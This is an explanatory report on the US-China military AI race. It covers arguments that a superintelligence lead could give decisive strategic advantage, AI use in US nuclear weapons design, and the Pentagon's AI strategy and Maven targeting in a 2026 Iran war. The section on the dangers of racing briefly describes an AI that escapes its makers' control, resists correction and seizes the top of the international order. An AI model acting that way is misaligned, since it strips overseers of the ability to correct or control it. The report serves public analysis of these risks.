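# The race for more capable military AI and the risk that one developer gains a decisive advantage

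## The argument that the first to build superior AI would dominate

The United States and China are both putting artificial intelligence (AI) to military use, and many people in Washington now describe the effort as a race. Some of their reasons would apply to any new weapon, since armies want faster analysis and cheaper drones. The larger fear is that, if AI keeps improving, the country with the best AI might become strong enough to impose its terms on any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. People who find this convincing conclude that their own country must build such AI first. Their critics answer that the attempt could start a war or produce AI that nobody controls.

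### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. Many writers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, perhaps quickly, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers could help build a better successor, which could then build a better one again. The statistician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

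US government usage has made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). His order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. The argument for racing concerns superintelligence in the older, technical sense.

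In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Both sides can end up arming even if neither wants a fight. A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Mutual assured destruction depends on this ability, because a state gains nothing by striking first if the victim can still retaliate. pimpale's blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists three conditions for it: leaders must be able and willing to order the retaliation, enough weapons must survive, and the retaliation must harm something the attacker cares about. Anyone who hopes to dominate a nuclear power has to prevent at least one of these conditions from being met.

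The single developer in the lead could be a state, a coalition, a company or a small group inside one of these. A state can reveal a new weapon and get its way by threat alone, but a company with a drone swarm, pimpale points out, has to keep it secret because the swarm loses its value once the government knows about it. A rogue employee might control a powerful system for a few hours, and the officers behind a coup might control one for a few days. Neither would have enough time if the decisive weapon took months to build.

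### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the central idea, a "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By his definition, an actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such an actor could create what Bostrom, writing in 2005, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

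This is a demanding standard, and it changes over time. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. A state that can ruin its rival but would be ruined in return doesn't meet this standard, nor does one that merely profits from being early. Economists and strategists call the extra benefit of building a technology first a first-mover advantage, which may or may not be decisive.

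Bostrom treated having a decisive advantage as separate from being willing to use it. pimpale prefers to combine the two, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. For example, a germ that kills 99% of humanity might be useful to a terrorist group, but a democracy could not use it. Under pimpale's test, which is narrower than Bostrom's and easier to apply, an actor has a decisive advantage if it could, alone and with plausible political will, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. An actor might meet this test without a war, for example through a treaty that punishes defectors severely enough.

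The likelihood of such an advantage also depends on how fast AI improves. In the early 2010s, some people working on these questions imagined AI jumping from human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks, leaving every competitor decades or centuries behind. If today's models led to superintelligence, pimpale would expect the transition to take months to years. Several projects could then be making it at the same time, with none of them far ahead.

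### How the idea entered policy

Americans were talking about an AI race before they began to fear that the winner would dominate. The researcher Mateusz, writing for the group Convergence Analysis, notes that in 2020 a US House Armed Services Committee report urged the country to win "the AI race", and that technology executives were soon warning that regulation would give China the lead. It was often unclear whether they meant anything more than ordinary economic competition. Mateusz dates the shift toward fear of domination to 2024 and attributes it mainly to two essays.

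Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the fullest case for racing in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and that a country that set them to work on weapons could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how such a gap affects a battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition had, by his estimate, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones.

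If AI squeezes decades of progress into a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could put one side decades ahead of its rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast, and that the advantage would probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent.

He did not expect the United States to keep its lead without effort. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States possesses, so it could plausibly build larger computing clusters. Its spies could also steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, from American laboratories, which he considered trivially easy to infiltrate. He had little hope for a treaty either. The arms control of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more gained a country little. But if a lead of a few months in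 AI is decisive, a country could gain dominance by cheating, and each side knows the other is aware of this.

Aschenbrenner also argued for racing on safety grounds. If the United States had a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure that it could trust its systems, whereas a two-month lead would leave no time to pause. In his account, once American victory was clear, Washington would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Before then, he wrote, the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", because those who were behind would have only a short time to disable the leader's computing clusters.

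Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gave the idea a more diplomatic form in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and share AI's benefits with every country that supported it (the carrot), until the holdouts were better off giving up the contest than facing a superior foe. He thought even a temporary lead might be enough, because the democracies might turn it into a lasting one, which he called an "eternal 1991". He wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived because he had no confidence that AI would favour democracy by itself.

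The physicist Max Tegmark considers the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US security interests. He described it as gaining ground in American and allied security circles, where some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei has since put more weight on what the winners might do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to wield it. According to The Decoder's summary, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

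In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's highest priority, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Under their definition, AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

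The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission based its general case on first-mover advantage, arguing that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour and reap economic benefits far into the century. That outcome falls short of world domination. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose criticism Mateusz relays, objected that the commissioners cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to build AGI for decisive advantage. Still, the proposal suited the mood in Washington, where Axios (2025) found broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China. A year later the Commission placed a high-priority recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. By September 2026 the president's version of the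 argument was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### The six claims

Advocates of racing seldom state all their assumptions. Mateusz finds four theses in their case: that AI conferring a decisive advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the country can get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that trying remains its best option even after rivals react. Public debate is mostly about the last of these. This section divides the case slightly further, into six claims that any state could make.

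1. More capable AI brings large military gains. Better models have to become better weapons, plans and production, and do so at scale.
2. The gains could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals. Without this, the leader has a stronger army but still faces retaliation.
3. The lead would last long enough to be used. Rivals may copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows, and the leader needs time to turn a model into forces in the field.
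4. Rivals will not hold back, so one must race. If they would hold back in return for the same restraint, an agreement might be the safer course.
5. Rivals could not or would not stop the leader by force. They would have to fail to sabotage or bomb the project, or decide against trying, while they still had the chance.
6. The winner would control its AI and use its power acceptably. This covers both a machine that escapes its makers and makers who turn into tyrants.

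Together, the first three claims imply that a decisive strategic advantage can be won. If only the first is true, the winner gains a more familiar kind of advantage, and Mateusz warns that both sides could end up in something like the nuclear stand-off, each heavily armed and neither dominant. A government need not be sure of all three claims to start racing. It may be enough to suspect that they are true and that its rival suspects the same, which is how a security dilemma begins.

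Support for claims 2 and 3 can also weaken claim 5, because the better the evidence that a leader will soon be able to overpower everyone else, the more reason others have to attack it first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have based a proposal for deterrence on this tension.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously but draw the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner. They name three dangers a country accepts when it races. The simplest is that it may lose, since at most one party can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. If the rival was not already racing, an American sprint may persuade it to start.

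A race could also trigger a war. Rivals can count each other's missiles and aircraft but have no good way to measure each other's AI, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger and both enter a crisis expecting to win. Fear of a coming shift in power could tempt the weaker side into a preventive attack, meant to stop its rival from gaining a future advantage. Competition also pushes states to automate more of their forces, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons, which leaves leaders less time to think. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence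 explosion.

Their third danger is that people could lose control of the AI itself, which has no real precedent in earlier arms races. Its makers might fail to give it the goals they intended, and a system far cleverer than they are could resist correction. How likely this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or more. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes the problem worse because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. The least careful competitor may therefore build it first, and more careful competitors, knowing this, are tempted to take fewer precautions. An AI that had escaped control might take the place at the top of the international order that a state with a decisive advantage would otherwise hold.

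Aschenbrenner had argued that the same danger was a reason to race, because a long lead would leave time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan depends on assumptions about how the Chinese and American governments would behave. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either submit to American terms or be defeated by force with acceptable losses. The American government would have to want to use its lead for safety work, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in an administration whose declared aim is global AI dominance.

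## Public records of AI in weapons design

The argument for racing begins with the claim that more capable AI brings large military gains. Weapons design is one area where those gains might appear, and the US nuclear weapons laboratories have published a good deal about their plans for AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, oversees the three laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The NNSA is responsible for the part of a weapon that explodes, and the Pentagon develops the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry it.

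These laboratories relied on computers long before they had AI. The United States no longer tests its nuclear weapons by exploding them, so designers simulate the explosions on supercomputers and check the results against smaller experiments and records of old tests. "AI is just another way of doing computers," says Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, in Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. He argues that since computers are useful in every part of weapons work, AI will be too. He adds that nobody in government is proposing to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. His comparison makes the programme sound less alarming, but the gains from AI could still be large, since earlier computing helped designers manage without explosive tests.

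### How AI could speed up design

The clearest public description of the work is in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, a list of 26 research problems from February 2026. One concerns the laboratories' records from more than eight decades of experiments and weapons tests. Many exist only as handwritten notes, printed pages or photographs. The department wants AI to read the material, extract the measurements, reconstruct the shapes of objects from drawings and pictures, and link them to the outcomes of past tests. A designer could then search the archive or feed an old test into a modern simulation. Lin has no doubt that the archive contains interesting things nobody has found yet.

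AI can also stand in for slow simulations. Engineers run a detailed simulation many times and train a smaller model, called a surrogate, on the inputs and results. The surrogate can then estimate almost instantly how a new design would behave, so engineers can reserve the supercomputer for the most promising designs. Its estimates become less reliable as a design departs from the training data, so the department wants surrogates that are consistent with known physics and include uncertainty estimates. Other AI tools would prepare the full simulations, for example by turning a list of requirements into settings and dividing a complicated shape into the small cells used in the calculation.

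Physical experiments also have a queue, because few facilities can do them. At Los Alamos, for instance, giant X-ray machines film mock materials at high speed as they implode. The department's answer is to use AI to schedule experiments, adjust them while they are running, and combine live measurements with simulations, so that each experiment yields as much information as possible. In materials research, robots can do the physical work as well. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) has a platform that designs, makes and tests alloys without human intervention.

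The last delay comes between design and production. Different organisations do the two jobs, and a design that proves hard to manufacture has to go back for changes. The department wants a shared computer model of the weapons and the factories, so that designers can see manufacturing problems early and both sides can adjust the design and the process together. It also wants language models to draft safety analyses and work plans for hazardous sites, and expects this to cut planning and documentation time by more than half.

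### The data loop

These uses can reinforce one another. Jacob Wentz describes the cycle in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. AI helps design a simulation or experiment, the laboratory runs it, and the results become training data for the next model, which should propose better experiments. Congress has funded the idea through a 2025 budget law, which gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry and calls for "self-improving" ones.

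Unlike an intelligence explosion, this loop mostly improves physics and engineering rather than AI research. Each round also needs supercomputer time or a physical experiment, which limits the loop's speed.

The loop could still favour whoever holds the data. AI companies are running short of good new material from the internet, and weapons data were never online. Wentz cites David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design and credits much of his success with AI to the exceptional quality of biology's databases. A rival that bought or copied an equally good general model would still lack the American test archive. It might also lack the means to produce new data, since few other places could repeat a recent experiment at Livermore's National Ignition Facility. Scientists there exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to intense neutron radiation to assess whether US warheads could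 survive enemy missile defences, according to Pleasanton Weekly's *What's cooking at the Livermore lab* (2025).

Los Alamos National Laboratory wants to do more than adapt commercial models. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a briefing sheet from its government-affairs staff, proposes building "frontier-class AI models" on the laboratory's experimental data, including weapons-test data, and speeding up every phase of design, experiment and production. The sheet requests sustained investment and contains no results from such a model.

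The size of the advantage is hard to judge. Russia and China have records of their own tests. A model can learn from simulated data only what the simulation's equations already contain, so the loop depends on real experiments to correct its errors. Data can also leak. Wentz points out that every company or university that joins a shared scientific cloud gives spies another way in, and that spies could steal valuable data from industry without breaking into a weapons laboratory.

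Wentz also warns that an intruder who only wanted a company's commercial secrets might appear to be probing nuclear systems, and that Washington might then retaliate more harshly than it would for ordinary theft. He thinks this could deter some attackers but make escalation more likely when an attack does occur.

### The Genesis Mission and its partners

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would get access to its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, the company described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. It promised that its researchers with security clearances would review the uses carefully and selectively.

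By August 2025, OpenAI's o3 model, which reasons through a problem before answering, was running on Venado, a supercomputer Los Alamos had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The three nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed fairly modest uses, including studying how plutonium ages and maintaining safeguards against biological threats. The acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration added that the agency was using AI to analyse diagnostic data and improve experimental designs.

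President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy is linking the supercomputers, data and instruments of its 17 national laboratories into one AI platform, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Much of the work is civilian, including fusion power and drug discovery. In the launch announcement, which Los Alamos reposted as *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the department said its aim for the nuclear stockpile was to ensure its safety and reliability.

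A week later, NNSA asked AI developers, universities and others for ideas and stated broader aims. It said its part in the mission included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines", as well as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2025). When the list of 26 challenges appeared, Scientific American counted seven on nuclear weapons and national security. Four would support the arsenal through the work on archives, experiments, production handoff and safety paperwork described above. The other three would help detect nuclear threats, spot illicit weapons work or trace nuclear material to its source. The seven do not include another challenge on the list, which concerns materials for nuclear deterrence.

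In July 2026 the list grew to 33, and one of the additions deals directly with weapons design. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* document describes a plan by the department and the Pentagon to use AI on "conventional and nuclear weapon components and full systems", which they expect will cut development from years to months. It identifies large metal castings and forgings as a bottleneck but names no specific missile, drone or warhead. It justifies this policy by claiming that rivals will not hold back. It cites adversaries' "clear intent" to speed up their own weapons development, but it gives no examples.

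Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA, has been the most explicit. His *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) says that the government will use the Genesis platform to improve warhead designs, and that NNSA wants to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned. Williams denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China and calls the contest a "capabilities race". He thinks the ability to field tailored nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from introducing new kinds of their own. But rivals might equally respond by building the same ability, creating a security dilemma.

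In about 20 months, public descriptions of AI's nuclear role shifted from reducing the risk of war to designing new weapons. Some of this shift may only reflect who was speaking, since the first description came from a company with a reputation to protect.

The government needs such companies because it no longer leads the field. Williams told an Amazon conference that his agency was the world's main customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that industry's spending on AI is now far greater. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace," he said, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of Energy in December 2025 that leaves specific projects to later contracts, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). In January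 2026 NNSA began a $10 million pilot with Amazon's cloud business in a classified environment. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* cites federal spending records showing that the agency's weapons office is paying for it. If the best models come from companies that also sell to other customers, a weapons laboratory's advantage must lie mainly in its data, computers and staff.

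### What the government is spending

Most of the sums that officials have announced for AI also cover civilian science, so their total is not a budget for AI in weapons design. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies, for work ranging from childhood cancer to the electricity grid. The Pentagon expects to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the following year. Its research chief, Emil Michael, spoke mainly of quantum computing, digital models of physical systems and weak supply chains when he discussed the money, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

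The Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis research projects in July 2026, from a programme with $293 million available. National laboratories lead 87 and universities 168, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Livermore announced that it would lead ten projects and join 19 others. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that monitors the laboratory, notes that these projects include laser-plasma experiments, precision manufacturing of fusion targets and autonomous experimental systems. Livermore's weapons work draws on some of the same facilities and skills, so even projects in basic science may strengthen it. These first awards are partly a trial. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* describes the task as rigorously evaluating whether AI can accelerate discovery or improve predictions.

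NNSA's ordinary budget is much larger. The agency asked Congress for $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027, including $27.4 billion for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The weapons request is 35% above the regular 2026 appropriation, or about 13% above the 2026 total including extra money from the 2025 budget law.

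Part of this funding would pay for faster design, with or without AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports a request of $499 million for a new "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme, up from $305 million for the offices it replaces. A separate $100 million line suggests work on three new weapons, one of which is probably a bomb for attacking deep bunkers. AI plays no part in Liang's account. If new warheads arrive sooner, it may be hard to tell how much AI contributed and how much was due to money and reorganisation.

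### A measured speed-up

The best public evidence that AI has already saved time is Aires Tide, an 11-foot metal cone that NNSA unveiled in June 2026. It is a test vehicle for measuring the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. According to Williams, engineers at the laboratories entered the requirements for the vehicle and its payloads, and a commercial frontier model produced thousands of options. Simulations on El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer, narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design over several rounds, and people made the final selection. A 3D printer produced the body as seven nested pieces in less than six days.

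Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the laboratory's researchers and their partners designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months. This normally takes about two years, so the process was roughly five times faster. NNSA (2026) claims, without showing the calculation, that it was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper. Williams puts the saving at perhaps tenfold for each flight test.

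Even the lowest of these figures would be impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. Printing the body in one go saved a lot of time by itself, and none of the three accounts includes a comparison with a team that had the printer but not the model. An industry team had also spent most of a year installing its model on Venado. Later projects may not have to repeat that work, so the gain could grow.

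Aires Tide is also far from being a warhead. It contains no nuclear explosive, and Sandia built it as a demonstration rather than for production. In May the laboratories dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah, at least once using a half-size version released from a balloon. A warhead descending from space endures much harsher conditions. If a test vehicle fails, the laboratories lose money and some data, but a warhead has to work after years in storage, and they must establish this without exploding one.

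The other speed-ups in the Genesis documents are goals, not results. For example, the Department of Energy hopes that AI will invent and test new ways to purify plutonium in days instead of months. None of the announcements identifies a weapon that AI has made more accurate, reliable or destructive. This is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because NNSA would have good reason to keep it secret and the laboratories run their most sensitive AI work on classified machines. The public record supports the view that AI can shorten some engineering tasks, but it doesn't show whether the resulting weapons are better.

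### Factories, chips and oversight

Faster design will do little to increase the number of new weapons until the plants that make their plutonium cores, called pits, are working. Each new warhead needs a pit, and national policy is to produce 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a future plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. NNSA is seeking $4.9 billion for this work in fiscal 2027 alone, according to Liang. AI might help run the plants. But a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require preventing it from retaliating, and new warheads alone would not do that.

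The AI boom has made one part of the laboratories' work harder. Weapons simulations need high-precision arithmetic, but chip makers now design mainly for AI, which gains little from it. Officials at Sandia are worried enough to be testing chips from an Israeli start-up, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. By some measures, high-precision performance has fallen in Nvidia's new Rubin chips. NNSA (2026) has chosen the platform built around those chips for Mission and Vision, the next two supercomputers at Los Alamos. This may not matter much if AI surrogates can replace enough of the full simulations, but the laboratories still need precise simulations to train and check the surrogates.

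Lin worries most that people will trust AI too much, especially when assessing a nuclear attack. He says many wrongly think of it as "an oracle that can tell you truth". Tri-Valley CAREs has a similar concern about everyday work at Livermore, where about 89% of the requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons. A bad AI summary that would be a nuisance in an office could, at a site with plutonium and high explosives, determine what protective equipment a worker wears or whether a dangerous job goes ahead. The group also fears that weapons work will speed up while public scrutiny stays slow, and that more decisions will rest on classified data and proprietary software that outsiders cannot examine.

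Officials reply that people remain in charge, and the Genesis plans call for human approval and audit logs. Tri-Valley CAREs considers these promises too vague. It wants rules on when the laboratories may use AI, independent checks of the AI's output, written records of uncertainty, and someone accountable for wrong recommendations.

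## The record of AI in war planning and targeting

The public record of AI use is fuller for war planning than for weapons design. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy for using AI throughout the US military, and seven weeks later US forces used AI to help run an air war against Iran.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the strategy on 9 January in a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He declared that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He believes the United States already leads in military use of AI, helped by its computing power, AI companies, capital markets and two decades of combat data. In the unclassified text, he names no rival and does not estimate how close one might be. He assumes that rivals will not hold back, and most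 of his orders follow from that assumption.

He set up seven "pace-setting projects" and wanted first demonstrations within six months. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of using AI in combat, and by May it was testing semi-autonomous drone swarms. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These agents would do work ranging from planning campaigns to executing the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations for testing tactics.

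Two more projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn knowledge of foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant would replace "static postures" of deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a phrase Hegseth did not explain.

The last two bring AI into everyday work. Enterprise Agents covers office tasks, and GenAI.mil is a portal that offers commercial models to the department's three million staff. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, reported to Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that there were more than 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, some of which give guidance on the law of armed conflict. The department had trained about 30,000 people, or one for every 40 users. In June, Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that less than half the staff were using AI and that it was unclear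 whether the resulting work was any good.

### Less time for testing

Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. Testers would therefore have at most a month before a model went into use. By the time they understood its weaknesses, its successor might be due, and their findings might not apply to it. Approval to run software on military networks can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, so the deadline requires a different kind of approval, not just quicker paperwork. Stanley's office is reviewing the approval process.

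A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification, as well as contracting and hiring. A tester who wants more time may therefore have to persuade officials whose job is to remove delays. The board's power to grant waivers does not show how many it has granted.

The reporting rules also encourage speed. Project leaders must report every month on how fast they are deploying AI, and later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Hegseth did not ask for a similar monthly report on errors. Managers therefore have good reason to field a system early and less reason to look for faults. Even the planners of military exercises risk a funding review if they make no meaningful use of AI.

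He also ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which would remove limits set by suppliers. Anthropic refused to accept such terms, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

All this rests on Hegseth's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI does what people intend. He offered no estimate of either risk. His reasoning depends on the race, because a country that stops to test falls behind and may gain little safety if a rival will field its systems anyway. A rival's defence minister could reason in the same way, which is how Rendall and colleagues expect a race to weaken precautions.

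The strategy calls for constant experiments in the field, with feedback within days, so more of the testing happens after a system is in use. This is a sensible way to improve a tool that summarises cargo movements, since users can spot and report a bad summary, but a poor way to discover that a targeting tool makes mistakes.

Defenders of the strategy reply that delay also leads to deaths. Stanley told Congress that the old way of buying technology often delivered systems that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. Before Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, and tired people miss things and misread what they see. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) recalls that a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021 after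 a misidentification. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, Stanley argues that people and machines checking each other could "drastically reduce the errors", and says his office tests its algorithms diligently.

The other half of the reply is that the strategy is supposed to help deter China. A rival that thinks American forces are slow to find and hit targets may be more tempted to attack. These are good arguments against slow purchasing but weaker ones against testing, because switching to a machine saves lives only if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it helps or replaces, and someone has to measure whether it does.

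### How Maven works

Project Maven began in 2017, when the Pentagon was collecting drone video faster than its analysts could watch it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the most complete public description of the current product, the Maven Smart System.

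Maven first gathers data from sources that include satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources, and the number has since grown. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, which analysts can confirm or reject. Everything appears on one map. When an operator selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to do this work across eight or nine systems, moving information between them by hand.

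During the Iran war, Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude, which can answer questions in ordinary English, summarise intelligence reports and look for patterns across thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask for targets of one kind, such as radar stations or senior officers, and have the system rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. It also drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026).

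In exercises held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. One anonymous official has claimed that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it five times faster again. But Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times, which makes the analysts who check the yellow boxes especially important.

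### The war on Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

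Officials have given different figures for the time saved, which may all be right because they concern different steps. Stanley told Congress that targeting had gone from "days into seconds" and that coordinating it across the Middle East had gone from weeks to hours. Officials involved in a later Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that much of the work of preparing target lists had taken several minutes, when it once took hours. None of these figures includes how long a person spent examining each target.

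Planners also used Maven to move supplies. US Transportation Command, which carries troops and cargo for the rest of the military, put data scientists on its operations floor, where they built about 33 small applications in two weeks. One summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. About half of the applications were still in use in the autumn. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* cautions that the numbers all come from one official. The account is plausible, though, and may support Hegseth's methods better than the air strikes do. Operators got a rough tool within a day, complained about it, and kept it only if it helped.

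All this took a great deal of computing power. Breaking Defense reports that use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89% in a month, and that demand peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write, and 20 billion is roughly what 80,000 heavy users of a commercial chatbot might use in a day. Stanley told a conference that his "biggest fear is really not the adversary at this point" but that computing capacity would not keep up. His department was looking for more capacity at every level of classification. His plans include data centres of more than 100 megawatts on military land, where the Pentagon could train its own large models on secret data.

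The shortage gives the government a reason to relax other rules. A lawsuit accuses AI data centres in Mississippi of operating illegally and polluting the surrounding area, and the Justice Department has defended them as necessary for national security. In *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, Terrill (2026) connects the case to the war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury.

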